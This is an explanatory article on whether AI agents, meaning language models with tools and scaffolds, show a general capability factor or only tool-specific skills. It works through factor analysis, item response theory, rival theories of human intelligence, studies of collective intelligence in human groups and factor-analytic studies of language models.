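# Do tool-using AI systems have a general capability factor, or only a collection of skills?

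## What is the question, and which ideas does it rest on?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop by a second program. The language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Agents repair software, search the web and move money. A general capability factor, if agents have one, would be a single underlying ability that affects their results on many unlike tasks. The alternative is that an agent has about as many separate skills as it has tools, and that a high overall score is only the sum of those skills. Psychologists have argued over a similar question about people since 1904, and researchers now apply the psychologists' main statistical method, factor analysis, to AI systems. The answer also affects how much safety testers can learn about agents by testing the models they are built on.

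Two hypothetical agents take the same tests in six domains: software repair, data analysis, web research, chemistry, contract review and travel booking. The first, the generalist, has a strong model and two tools, a web browser and a shell (a program that runs typed commands on a computer). The second, the toolbox agent, has a weak model and six specialised tools, one for each domain. Each agent solves 60 percent of the tasks. They then take tests in a seventh domain, insurance claims, for which neither has a dedicated tool. The generalist might look up the rules in its browser, write a short script and solve half of the new tasks. The toolbox agent has no suitable tool, so it must rely on its weak model and might solve one in twenty.

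Nobody could tell this from the average of 60 percent. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) objects to the usual practice of reporting one overall solve rate because agents can fail on different tasks in the same benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for different reasons. Correct answers can also have different sources. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) observes that they may come from sound reasoning, a memorised pattern or a search with a tool, and an accuracy score does not distinguish these. Six separate domain scores would be better than one average, but they would not distinguish the two agents if both scored 60 percent in every domain.

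The agents differ in how far their test results can predict performance on anything else. In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue that prediction is the main reason to measure underlying abilities instead of tasks. They consider a driving test reasonable if the goal is a car that drives safely, but a measure of spatial reasoning more useful for predicting performance across navigation, rotated shapes and engineering blueprints. Their argument works only where the underlying ability exists, and the toolbox agent's six scores may reflect only its six tools.

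### What an agent consists of

The system being tested is a composite of a language model, its tools and its scaffold. The scaffold, which engineers also call a harness, is the program around the model that sets its prompts, tools, memory, retries and stopping rule. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its engineering guidance that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. A bare model is the same language model without tools or scaffold.

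*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven such systems, most of them coding agents, and identifies seven parts that every design has to address. They are the loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory, safety controls, the coordination of sub-agents, and the way users add new capabilities.

A single task shows how the parts interact. Suppose a user reports that a program crashes on 29 February and asks the agent to fix it. The scaffold combines its standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool into a prompt, which it sends to the model. The model can only produce text, so it writes a request to search the code for functions that handle dates. The scaffold runs the search, adds the output to the history and sends the longer history back to the model, whose next request depends on what the search found.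 If the search found the faulty function, the model requests an edit and then a run of the program's tests. If the machine has no search command, a capable model requests another command that does the same job, while a weaker one may repeat the failed request until the scaffold's step limit ends the run. Otherwise the run ends when the model returns an answer with no tool request.

Success here depends on both the model and the scaffold. The model chose the commands and recovered when one was missing, but the scaffold determined which commands were available, how much history the model received and how many attempts it had. For this reason, two products with the same model can feel completely different, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*.

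Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, distinguishes narrow-purpose tools, which work in a constrained environment, from general-purpose tools, which give access to an unconstrained one. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency is narrow-purpose, while a browser, a shell or control of a computer's mouse is general-purpose. About 14 percent of the 177,436 public tools Stein classified were general-purpose, but they accounted for 45 percent of downloads. The line between the types is not sharp. When six experts labelled samples of the software packages that supply these tools, they agreed with the study's automatic classification 72 percent of the time, which Stein rates as only fair agreement after correcting for chance.

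The distinction matters because the number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to what it can do. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues examined, has one tool, a shell, and a core of about 100 lines of code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools. In spring 2026 the two had similar scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. Mini-SWE-Agent scored at least 74 percent and Claude Code scored 72.7 percent. They ran on different models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tools, but it does show that one general tool can be enough for a high score. A strong model can also use a shell to write a narrow tool it lacks, in which case the tool is partly a product of the model's ability.

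### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts from a table with one row per test-taker and one column per test. An analyst computes the correlation between each pair of tests, which is a number between −1 and 1. It is positive when test-takers who do well on one test tend to do well on the other, and zero when the two sets of scores have no linear relation. If every pair of tests correlates positively, the pattern is called a positive manifold.

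The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported the classic case in *General Intelligence* (1904). He compared boys' ranks in four subjects at a preparatory school with their musical talent and their ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
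| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, including those between music and mathematics and between Classics and the ability to tell tones apart. The chief correlation came from only 22 boys, though Spearman calculated that chance could hardly have produced it. He concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw, in different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets leave open whether there is one function or several. He regarded finding out what the function was as a later and very different task.

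In modern notation, the one-factor model for test *j* is

x_j = λ_j g + e_j

Here x_j is a test-taker's score on test *j*, g is that test-taker's standing on the general factor, and e_j is everything that affects this test alone, including luck. The loading λ_j measures how strongly scores on the test depend on g. When the scores and g each have a variance of 1, the square of the loading is the share of the test's variance that g accounts for. Spearman put the correlation with general intelligence at 0.70 for music and 0.44 for telling weights apart, so the shares are 49 percent and 19 percent.

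The model makes a checkable claim about correlations. If the e terms of different tests are independent of one another, then g is the only thing that two tests have in common, and their correlation must equal the product of their loadings. Take three imagined agent tests. Software repair and data analysis correlate at 0.72, software repair and web research at 0.63, and data analysis and web research at 0.56. To find the loading of software repair, multiply its two correlations and divide by the third:

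λ₁² = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81, so λ₁ = 0.9

Data analysis then has a loading of 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.8, and web research has a loading of 0.63 / 0.9 = 0.7. The general factor accounts for 81, 64 and 49 percent of the variance in the three tests, about 65 percent on average.

This exact fit is not evidence for the model, because three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, leaving none to test the model against. Adding a fourth test provides that check. Suppose travel booking correlates with software repair at 0.54, which gives it a loading of 0.6. The model then predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 between travel booking and data analysis, and of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 between travel booking and web research. If the second correlation is actually 0.60, one factor is not enough. Travel booking and web research have something in common besides g, and the obvious candidate is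 a browser that some agents have and others lack.

A factor describes differences among test-takers, so it belongs to a population. Extracting one requires scores from many agents, not just the generalist and the toolbox agent, and the result depends on which agents the analyst includes.

Many studies use principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis but treats all the variance in the scores as common to the tests. Factor analysis first separates out the variance unique to each test, as *Dimensionality Reduction in Surrogate Modeling* explains. Principal component analysis can therefore make a general factor look stronger than it is. In the three-test example, the first principal component accounts for 76 percent of the variance, while the common factor accounts for 65 percent.

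Analysts also have to decide how many factors to keep. Each component has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variance it accounts for, on a scale where each test contributes 1. An old rule is to keep every component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1. With few test-takers, random noise alone can produce eigenvalues above 1, so analysts who follow the rule keep too many components. Parallel analysis, which *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes, corrects for this. Analysts generate perhaps 100 tables of random numbers with the same dimensions as the real one, and keep factors only as long as each real eigenvalue exceeds the average, or the 95th percentile, of the corresponding eigenvalues from the random tables.

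### From tests to single tasks

Factor analysis usually works on whole test scores. Item response theory (IRT) works on individual tasks and estimates two things together, the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each task. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability that agent *i* solves task *j* as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − β_j))

where θ_i is the agent's ability, β_j is the task's difficulty and e is the constant 2.718. When ability equals difficulty the agent succeeds half the time. An ability one unit above the difficulty gives 73 percent, and two units give 88 percent. Ge and colleagues use this formula for coding agents and then extend it, splitting θ into a part for the model and a part for the scaffold.

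The formula assigns each agent one ability for all tasks, so it assumes the generality in question here and cannot be used to discover it. Fitted to the first six domains, it would give the generalist and the toolbox agent the same θ and predict the same success for both on insurance claims. Versions of IRT with several abilities per test-taker avoid this assumption but need more data.

### The competing hypotheses

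Two quantities are in competition. Integrated competence is ability that serves many tasks at once, including the ability to choose tools, combine them and replace one that fails. Tool breadth is the number of task domains for which a system holds a working tool or a specialised routine. An extension of the one-factor equation has room for both:

x_ij = λ_j g_i + δ_j t_ij + e_ij

The score of agent *i* in domain *j* now depends on the agent's general ability g_i and on t_ij, which is 1 if the agent has a working tool made for that domain and 0 otherwise. The coefficient δ_j is the gain from such a tool.

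Under the integrated-competence hypothesis, the loadings λ_j are substantial in nearly every domain and the gains δ_j are small beside them. Like the generalist, an agent that does well in six domains should then do fairly well in a seventh for which it has no tool, and it should lose little performance when one tool is removed, as long as another can do the job.

Under the tool-breadth hypothesis, by contrast, the gains δ_j are large and the loadings λ_j are close to zero. An agent's average score then rises with the number of domains its tools cover, and its success in one domain doesn't help predict its success in a domain where it has no tool. Removing the chemistry tool should sharply lower the chemistry score and leave the other five unchanged. The toolbox agent comes close to this pattern, although even a weak model has to recognise which tool to call.

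The hypothesis between these two is that agents have a general core with tool-specific skills on top, so both coefficients are substantial. Spearman's data showed a similar pattern. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, the element common to the Latin pair correlated at 0.86 with the element common to the French pair, which left 26 percent of the variance in each unshared. Agents that have the same browser or chemistry software could partly resemble one another in the same way. The equation may still be too simple for them, because it gives every agent the same benefit from a given tool, and a strong model may benefit more than a weak one.

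A positive manifold among agents would be compatible with all three hypotheses. It would fit even the second, because a developer who equips an agent well for one domain may also equip it well for the others.

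## Can a general factor appear without a general ability?

A general factor can appear without a general ability, as a short calculation proves. Suppose a large population of agents takes tests in twelve domains. An agent scores 1 in a domain if it has a working tool for that domain and 0 otherwise. The language models don't affect the scores, so in the extended equation every loading λ_j is zero and every gain δ_j is 1, which is the purest form of the tool-breadth hypothesis.

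Developers differ in how much they spend on tools, so each agent *i* has its own probability p_i of having a tool in any given domain, perhaps 0.9 for a product with a large budget and 0.1 for a neglected one. For a given p_i, the twelve tools are independent, so an agent with a chemistry tool is no more likely to have a travel tool.

An agent scores 1 in both of two domains with probability p_i². Averaging over the population gives the covariance of the two domains, which measures how far their scores rise and fall together:

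Cov(x_j, x_k) = E[p²] − (E[p])² = Var(p)

Here E is the average over all agents, and Var(p) is the variance of p. Whenever some agents are better equipped than others, Var(p) is above zero and the population has a positive manifold without any general ability.

Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. Half of all agents have a tool in any one domain, so each score has a variance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and every correlation is (1/12) / (1/4) = 1/3. When *n* tests all correlate at *r*, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* and each of the others is 1 − *r*. With 12 domains, the largest is 4.67, which is 39 percent of the total of 12, and the other eleven are each 0.67. Keeping only factors with eigenvalues above 1 would leave one factor, as would parallel analysis with enough agents. The one-factor model also fits these correlations exactly, with a loading of 0.58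 in every domain.

Because the loadings are equal, the factor score ranks agents by the sum of their twelve results, which is the number of tools they have. That number correlates at 0.93 with p_i, so the "general factor" accurately measures how generously a developer equipped the agent.

A general factor that reflects only how many tools developers supplied would still predict success in new domains. An agent that succeeds in six domains has a 7 in 8 chance of succeeding in a seventh, and an agent that fails in all six has a 1 in 8 chance, because a developer who supplied six tools has probably supplied another. But agents without a tool for the seventh domain all score zero there, however high their factor scores. Good prediction across a battery is therefore weak evidence of integrated competence unless the analyst knows which agents had a tool for the new task.

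The result depends on unequal budgets. If every developer chose exactly six of the twelve tools at random, having one tool would make each of the others slightly less likely, so every correlation would be −1/11 and there would be no general factor. If budgets were unequal but developers bought tools in packs of three, domains in the same pack would correlate perfectly and domains in different packs would still correlate at 1/3. The eigenvalues would be 6, 2, 2, 2 and then zeros. An analyst would find a general factor with narrower factors beneath it, as is usual in human intelligence tests.

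### A general ability that leaves no factor

Agents can also share a general ability without a general factor appearing in their scores. Suppose thirty developers build agents on the same strong model, so that all thirty have the same general ability g. In any one domain, the contribution of general ability to the score, λ_j g_i, is then the same for every agent, and adding the same number to every score doesn't change the correlations between domains. If the rest of each score is independent luck, those correlations are all zero and no general factor appears, even though each agent may solve most of the tasks in all twelve domains. Replacing the model with a much weaker one would lower every agent's results in every domain, but the correlations would still be zero.

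The same logic applies in less extreme cases. Suppose each domain score is the sum of general ability and independent luck, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Two domains then correlate at 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5. Now suppose the sample includes only agents that run on leading models of nearly equal strength, so the standard deviation of general ability is 2 points while that of luck is still 10. The correlation falls to 4 / (4 + 100) = 0.04, even though the agents work in exactly the same way. A weak factor among agents may therefore mean only that their models are too similar for a general ability to show.

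Human intelligence research has the same limitation. Nearly every adult has memory and language, and nobody could take an intelligence test without them, but an ability that all test-takers have equally adds nothing to the correlations between their scores. In 1957 Lee Cronbach described a split in psychology between research on how minds work and research on how people differ. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that a perfect account of how people do arithmetic might not explain why some do it better than others. They list general intelligence among the famous cases of confusing these two questions, because a single factor in test scores does not imply a single intelligence module in the brain.

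*Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* reports that theorists of general intelligence interpret a factor extracted from differences among people as an ability that operates within each person. This inference may be correct, but it needs evidence from outside the table of correlations. With agents, some of that evidence is easy to get, because an analyst can look up which model and which tools each agent has.

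### Three ways to explain human *g* without a general ability

Spearman's correlations have other possible explanations, and Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman, proposed one in 1916. In his theory, the mind consists of a great many small elements, which he called bonds. Each test draws on a sample of them, and two tests correlate because they have some bonds in common. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* adds the assumption that every bond has the same chance of entering a test, which makes the theory work mathematically.

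The theory imitates the one-factor model remarkably closely. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds, that their strengths vary independently and equally from person to person, and that a test score is the sum of the strengths of the bonds the test uses. One test uses 810 bonds and another uses 640. If the selection is random they share about 518, and their correlation is

518 / √(810 × 640) = 0.72

In the first section's example, software repair and data analysis had this same correlation of 0.72, the product of their loadings of 0.9 and 0.8. These loadings are the square roots of 0.81 and 0.64, the fractions of the bonds that the two tests use. Under Thomson's theory, then, a high loading means only that a test uses many bonds.

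Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived the theory in 2009 and extended it to several factors. Van der Maas and colleagues write that, on this view, the positive manifold is essentially an artefact of measurement and would disappear if psychologists could build tests that each measured only one attribute. They add that such tests appear impossible to build.

For agents, the bonds could be components that several kinds of task use, such as a browser, a shell or a memory store. Web research and travel booking would then correlate because both depend on the browser. In the twelve-domain example, by contrast, no tool served two domains, and the correlations came entirely from unequal budgets. Tools can therefore produce a general factor in two ways, and both probably operate in a real population of agents.

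In 2016, Kovacs and Conway proposed a more structured account of this overlap, called process overlap theory. Some mental processes serve only one kind of task, such as verbal or spatial tasks. Others are executive processes, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind, which tests of every kind require. In their account, the executive processes also act as a bottleneck. A person who loses track of a problem halfway through will fail it, even with a large vocabulary. The theory predicts that the tests that demand the most attention and memory should have the highest loadings on the general factor, and that two tests should correlate more strongly the more processes they share.

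Something similar could happen in agents. In any domain, an agent on a long task has to keep track of what it has tried, notice when a command has failed and pick another tool. These abilities are part of integrated competence. If they were the main source of the correlations among agents, the general factor would reflect something worth calling a general competence, even though that competence would consist of several processes that could vary separately. Thomson's theory and process overlap theory both explain a general factor without a single cause, but they would support quite different conclusions about an agent.

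The theory called mutualism explains the correlations by growth. Van der Maas and colleagues adapted it in 2006 from ecology, where mathematical models describe species that help one another to thrive. Abilities start out unrelated and help one another develop. Language helps a child to think, for example, and thinking helps the child to learn language. The growth of ability x_i follows

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_j x_i / K_i

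The first term is ordinary growth at rate a_i towards a limit K_i, which depends on a person's genes and environment. The second term adds the help from every other ability *j*, and M_ij is the strength of that help. Setting the growth to zero gives the level at which the ability settles:

x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others. In the proof, the limits are uncorrelated, so no single source of differences exists at the start. Abilities become correlated because a person with a high limit for vocabulary also ends up slightly better at everything that vocabulary helps.

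If twelve abilities have limits that vary independently and equally, and each ability gains 0.055 points for every point of each other ability, then every correlation is 1/3, exactly as in the population of tools. More generally, van der Maas and colleagues report that mutualism with equal interactions implies exactly the same covariances as a one-factor model with equal loadings. They also stress that sparse and weak interactions are enough, even if a few are negative. This matters because practice in one skill usually does little for unrelated ones. In the example, however, many weak effects add up to a strong one, and the average ability settles at about two and a half times its own limit.

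The table lists four mechanisms that all produce twelve tests with correlations of 1/3.

| Mechanism | Assumption that gives the correlation of 1/3 | What the factor score measures |
|---|---|---|
| One general ability | Every test has a loading of 0.58 | That ability, with some error |
| Tool breadth | The chance of having a tool is spread evenly from 0 to 1 | The number of tools |
| Bonds | Every test draws on a random third of the bonds | The overall strength of the bonds |
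| Mutualism | Each ability gains 0.055 points per point of each other ability | The average of twelve separate limits |

Testing more people or agents would only make the estimate of 1/3 more precise. The mechanisms differ in what should happen when something changes, so psychologists have turned to data collected over time. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* describes a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and people who started with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model described these changes better than a model with a single g or one based on investment theory, in which people use their reasoning ability to acquire knowledge.

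Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. They also ran a simulation to check whether their method was biased towards mutualism. It showed that if a rival theory had been true, the method would have identified it almost every time with a sample of this size. The study is good evidence that vocabulary and reasoning help each other grow. It doesn't show how much of the whole positive manifold arises this way, and van der Maas and colleagues themselves allow that g, sampling and mutualism may all play a part.

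### The case for a common cause

Much of the dispute is about the direction of causation. A factor is reflective if it stands for a real attribute that causes the scores. For example, if someone reads several thermometers in many places, a factor analysis of the readings will find one factor, temperature. A factor is formative if it only summarises the scores, as an economic index summarises the performance of many companies without causing it. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* notes that most psychometric models treat g as reflective.

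Supporters of that view have serious arguments. If a test's loading depended on how many bonds it used, narrow tests should have low loadings, but the psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck pointed to very narrow tests with high ones. They also noted that scanning a display and scanning one's memory, which seem unrelated, sometimes correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards often correlate only modestly. Both observations are hard to explain with Thomson's theory, though van der Maas and colleagues are not certain how robust they are.

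Gilles Gignac objected to mutualism because he thought a web of separate interactions was very unlikely to produce correlations that a single factor could account for. He also argued that g is already stable from the age of three, whereas under mutualism the correlations should start low and grow through childhood. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was wrong. The equal-interactions result shows that such a web can at least produce correlations that a single factor fits perfectly.

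The most practical argument for a general ability comes from job performance. Schmidt and Hunter showed that tests of general intelligence predict performance across jobs and settings. This overturned a view many personnel psychologists held until about 1980, that a test which predicted success in a job at one firm might be useless for the same job at another. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) cites a recent estimate of 0.65 for the average correlation between test scores and job performance. A short test that measured only a few narrow skills would be unlikely to predict performance in so many different occupations.

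Still, a formative score can also predict well, as the tool count did in the twelve-domain example. After a century of research, researchers have not agreed on what the common cause would be. Candidates include brain size, working memory and the speed of information processing.

The causal interpretation has a better starting point with agents than with people, because all of an agent's scores depend on its model, an identifiable component that an experimenter can replace. The rival cause, the developer's tool budget, is just as easy to identify. Both exist in real agents, so researchers still need to measure how much each contributes to the differences among agents.

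### A general factor in human groups

All of this work treats the test-taker as a single mind, but an agent is a composite. The closest precedent for a factor analysis of composites comes from small groups of people. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 699 people to groups of two to five and tested each group as though it were one person.

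In their first study, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. The members first took an intelligence test individually. Each group then solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made joint moral judgements, planned a shopping trip and typed a text, and finally played checkers against a computer. The average correlation between the group tasks was 0.28. The first factor accounted for 43 percent of the variance and the second for 18 percent. Woolley and colleagues called the first factor *c*, for collective intelligence. A group's *c* score correlated at 0.52 with its checkers result, which was not used to calculate *c*.

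The second study had 152 groups, whose final task was to design a building. The first factor accounted for 44 percent of the variance and the second for 20 percent. When the researchers extracted only the common variance, the first factor accounted for 31 percent in the first study and 35 percent in the second.

The 43 percent mostly restates the average correlation, because five tests with an average correlation of 0.28 have a first eigenvalue of about 1 + 4 × 0.28 = 2.12, or 42 percent of the total. Five uncorrelated tests would give 20 percent. Rowe and colleagues list three criteria that Woolley and colleagues used for a collective factor: the first factor should explain 30 to 50 percent of the variance, it should explain at least twice as much as the next, and the members' intelligence should not account for it. Only the third bears on what the factor is. The population of agents with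 nothing but tools easily meets the two numerical criteria, with 39 percent for the first factor and less than 6 percent for the next.

The original result was surprising on that criterion. Over both studies, *c* correlated at just 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and at 0.19 with that of its most intelligent member. It correlated more strongly with how well members read emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups with more women also did better (0.23), apparently in large part because the women scored higher on that test. Groups scored lower when a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

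A comparison within the second study gives weak support to the same conclusion. When 63 people did the design task alone, their intelligence correlated with their results at 0.33. When groups did it, the correlation with the members' average intelligence was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Working together may have made intelligence less important, but with samples of this size, a gap that large would appear by chance more than a quarter of the time.

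### Does the group factor reduce to the members' ability?

In 2017, Bates and Gupta tested 106 groups in three studies. Like Woolley and colleagues, they found that all the tasks correlated positively, and a first component explained 40 to 50 percent of the variance. But the members' average IQ accounted for around 80 percent of the differences between groups. They concluded that the factor was the members' ordinary *g* and that *c* was unnecessary. How well members read emotions, how equally they shared the conversation and the proportion of women were not significantly related to the groups' scores.

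Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, doubted that group performance had much of a general factor. They reanalysed six published samples and found that the factor accounted for little of the variance in many of the tasks. They suspected that part of the remaining correlation came from groups that made little effort. Groups that don't try do badly on every task, which creates positive correlations even without differences in ability. Agent scores would show the same pattern if an agent's connection to its model often failed. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups* that the data did not support the claim that effort and members' abilities had inflated the correlations, though they agreed that the measures needed improvement.

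The results also depended on who did the research. Rowe and colleagues collected 19 samples with 1,359 groups. Woolley and affiliated authors reproduced the factor in every attempt, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. In the few studies that reported it, the correlation between *c* and the members' average IQ was 0.10 for the affiliated teams and 0.32 for the independent ones. The review also found some support for *c*, which correlated at 0.26 with performance on later group tasks across eight samples. The members' average IQ correlated with such performance at only 0.06, in a smaller set of five samples. However, about 80 percent of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably, and only one of the eight samples was independent.

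The original team produced the largest analysis. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. The best predictor was how a group collaborated, followed by its members' skill and then its composition. Carnegie Mellon University, where some of the researchers work, said the collaboration process was about twice as important as individual skill. But Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) object in *High-performing teams* that the analysis covered only the team's own studies and left out published work by others, most of which conflicts with its findings. The analysis is better evidence that the team's test battery gives consistent results than that groups in general have a collective intelligence.

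Neither restricted variation nor noise in *c* can explain why the members' share is 2 percent (the square of 0.15) in one set of studies and 80 percent in another. When researchers form groups of three at random, the groups' average intelligence has only 58 percent of the standard deviation found among individuals, so member ability can account for less of the difference between groups, much as in the agents that shared one model. But Bates and Gupta also formed their groups at random, so this restriction applies to both sets of studies. As for noise, five tasks with an average correlation of 0.28 give a score with a reliability of about 0.66, and correcting for that would raise the first study's correlation with members' average intelligence only from 0.19 to 0.23.

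The choice of tasks is a better explanation. Bates and Gupta's battery included missing letters, word fluency and abstract pattern puzzles, which all resemble items from individual IQ tests. Woolley and colleagues mixed one such puzzle task with typing, brainstorming and planning. This explanation fits a later comparison of published experiments by Graf-Drasch and colleagues, which found a single factor across well-structured tasks, which have one correct solution, but several factors across ill-structured tasks such as planning and creative work.

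Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, tested 105 pairs of people only on well-structured tasks. The members' intelligence correlated with the pair's collective intelligence at 0.65, which corresponds to 42 percent of the variance. The members' confidence and their ability to perceive emotions also helped predict the pair's collective intelligence. The correlation is high partly because individuals and pairs took parallel forms of the same reasoning test. Pairs are also easier to coordinate than larger groups.

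Researchers still disagree even about the number of factors. Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 29 student groups and found that two factors fitted better than one, roughly matching the distinction between acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) re-examine the 22 studies and now favour a hierarchy in which collective intelligence emerges from collective memory, attention and reasoning. The model fitted especially well in established groups, whose members had learned to work together. This brings the original team closer to process overlap theory, because their model now has several broad processes where it once had a single factor.

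On puzzles with a single right answer, much of a group's ability can be explained by the abilities of its members. For open-ended work that needs negotiation and planning, almost all the evidence that *c* reflects more than the members' abilities comes from the researchers who proposed it. An agent's ability may be easier to explain by its parts than a group's. Every member of a human group can reason, and the group has to combine what they think. In a typical agent, one model does most of the reasoning, so differences between models have more opportunity to affect every task.

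## Do language models without tools show a general factor?

Language models without tools that do well on one test usually do well on others, and several teams have found a strong general factor in the models' scores. Unequal access to tools cannot explain this factor, because these models have no tools. Researchers disagree about how many other factors there are, and about whether the general factor reflects one ability or only differences in the models' size and training.

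### The first two studies

The earliest results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models of the GPT-3 generation on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. The models ranged from 0.41 billion to 530 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has.

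The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Burnell and colleagues chose the number of factors using the Hull method, which balances a statistical model's fit against its complexity. This gave three factors, which together accounted for 82 percent of the variance. They interpreted the factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text), and concluded that the language models' capabilities were "not monolithic".

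The three factors were themselves correlated, however. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at 0.22. Spearman's one-factor model can be applied to these three correlations just as it was to three tests:

λ² = (0.51 × 0.43) / 0.22 = 0.997

Comprehension then has a loading of almost 1 on a general factor above all three, compared with 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. So the data are compatible with a general factor nearly identical to comprehension. The estimate is very rough, because with 29 models the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling runs from −0.14 to 0.53. The three-factor model also fitted poorly, though a Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, gave nearly the same three groups of tasks.

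Ilić and Gilles Gignac, the critic of mutualism, then ran a much larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of downloadable models. Many were slight variations of one another, so the researchers removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They used 12 tests, nine of them assembled from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

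All 66 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Ilić and Gignac had expected four groups of abilities familiar from human intelligence research, but a model with those four groups gave impossible estimates. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model also fit poorly. They settled on a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a narrower factor that is independent of it. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. The one narrower factor combined knowledge and reading.

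Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. Random error weakens correlations, and benchmarks contain less of it because they often have hundreds or thousands of questions. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The battery was also narrow. It had no spatial tests, and its three knowledge tests measured practically the same thing, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99.

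Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word intelligence. An intelligence test is supposed to present new problems, but a language model's training text may have contained similar ones. Gignac had argued elsewhere that the evidence fits achievement, or acquired expertise, better than intelligence. A pupil who has read more textbooks will get better marks in many subjects, just as a more intelligent pupil will. The study could not distinguish between the two explanations because it had no tests that were certain to be new to the models.

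### Later results, from one factor to eight

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed list of abilities in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks, with three prompts for each task, and found eight factors, including general language understanding, reading long documents, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Some of the factors are much better supported than others. Six tasks have loadings above 0.80 on the factor for reading long documents, while the highest loading on the factor for social and ethical judgement is 0.38, so that factor explains only 14 percent of the task's variance.

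The eight factors changed little when Maimon and colleagues left out any one task or a random 30 percent of the models. The researchers could also use the factors to estimate a new model's results on 32 tasks fairly accurately from its results on the other 12. The estimates were less accurate for newer models when the researchers had fitted the factors only to older ones.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, used confirmatory factor analysis. In this method, the analyst specifies several factor structures in advance, rather than letting the data suggest the factors, and tests how well each structure reproduces the correlations. They compared six structures, using answers from more than 4,000 Open LLM Leaderboard models to individual questions in six benchmarks. They preferred a bifactor model, with one general factor and a narrower factor for each benchmark.

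The general factor is needed to explain why benchmarks correlate, but it helps little in predicting single answers when the analyst already knows how a language model does on each benchmark. A statistical model with six unrelated factors, one per benchmark, had an average misfit of 0.09, where lower is better. The misfit was 0.06 with one general factor alone and 0.05 with the bifactor model. The researchers also predicted answers they had kept out of the analysis. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the bifactor model and the six unrelated factors both scored 0.95, and the general factor alone scored 0.90.

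None of the six structures fitted the data completely, because some pairs of questions remained correlated in ways that no factor explained. When Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled the questions among the benchmarks, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so a benchmark's name only partly indicates what its questions have in common.

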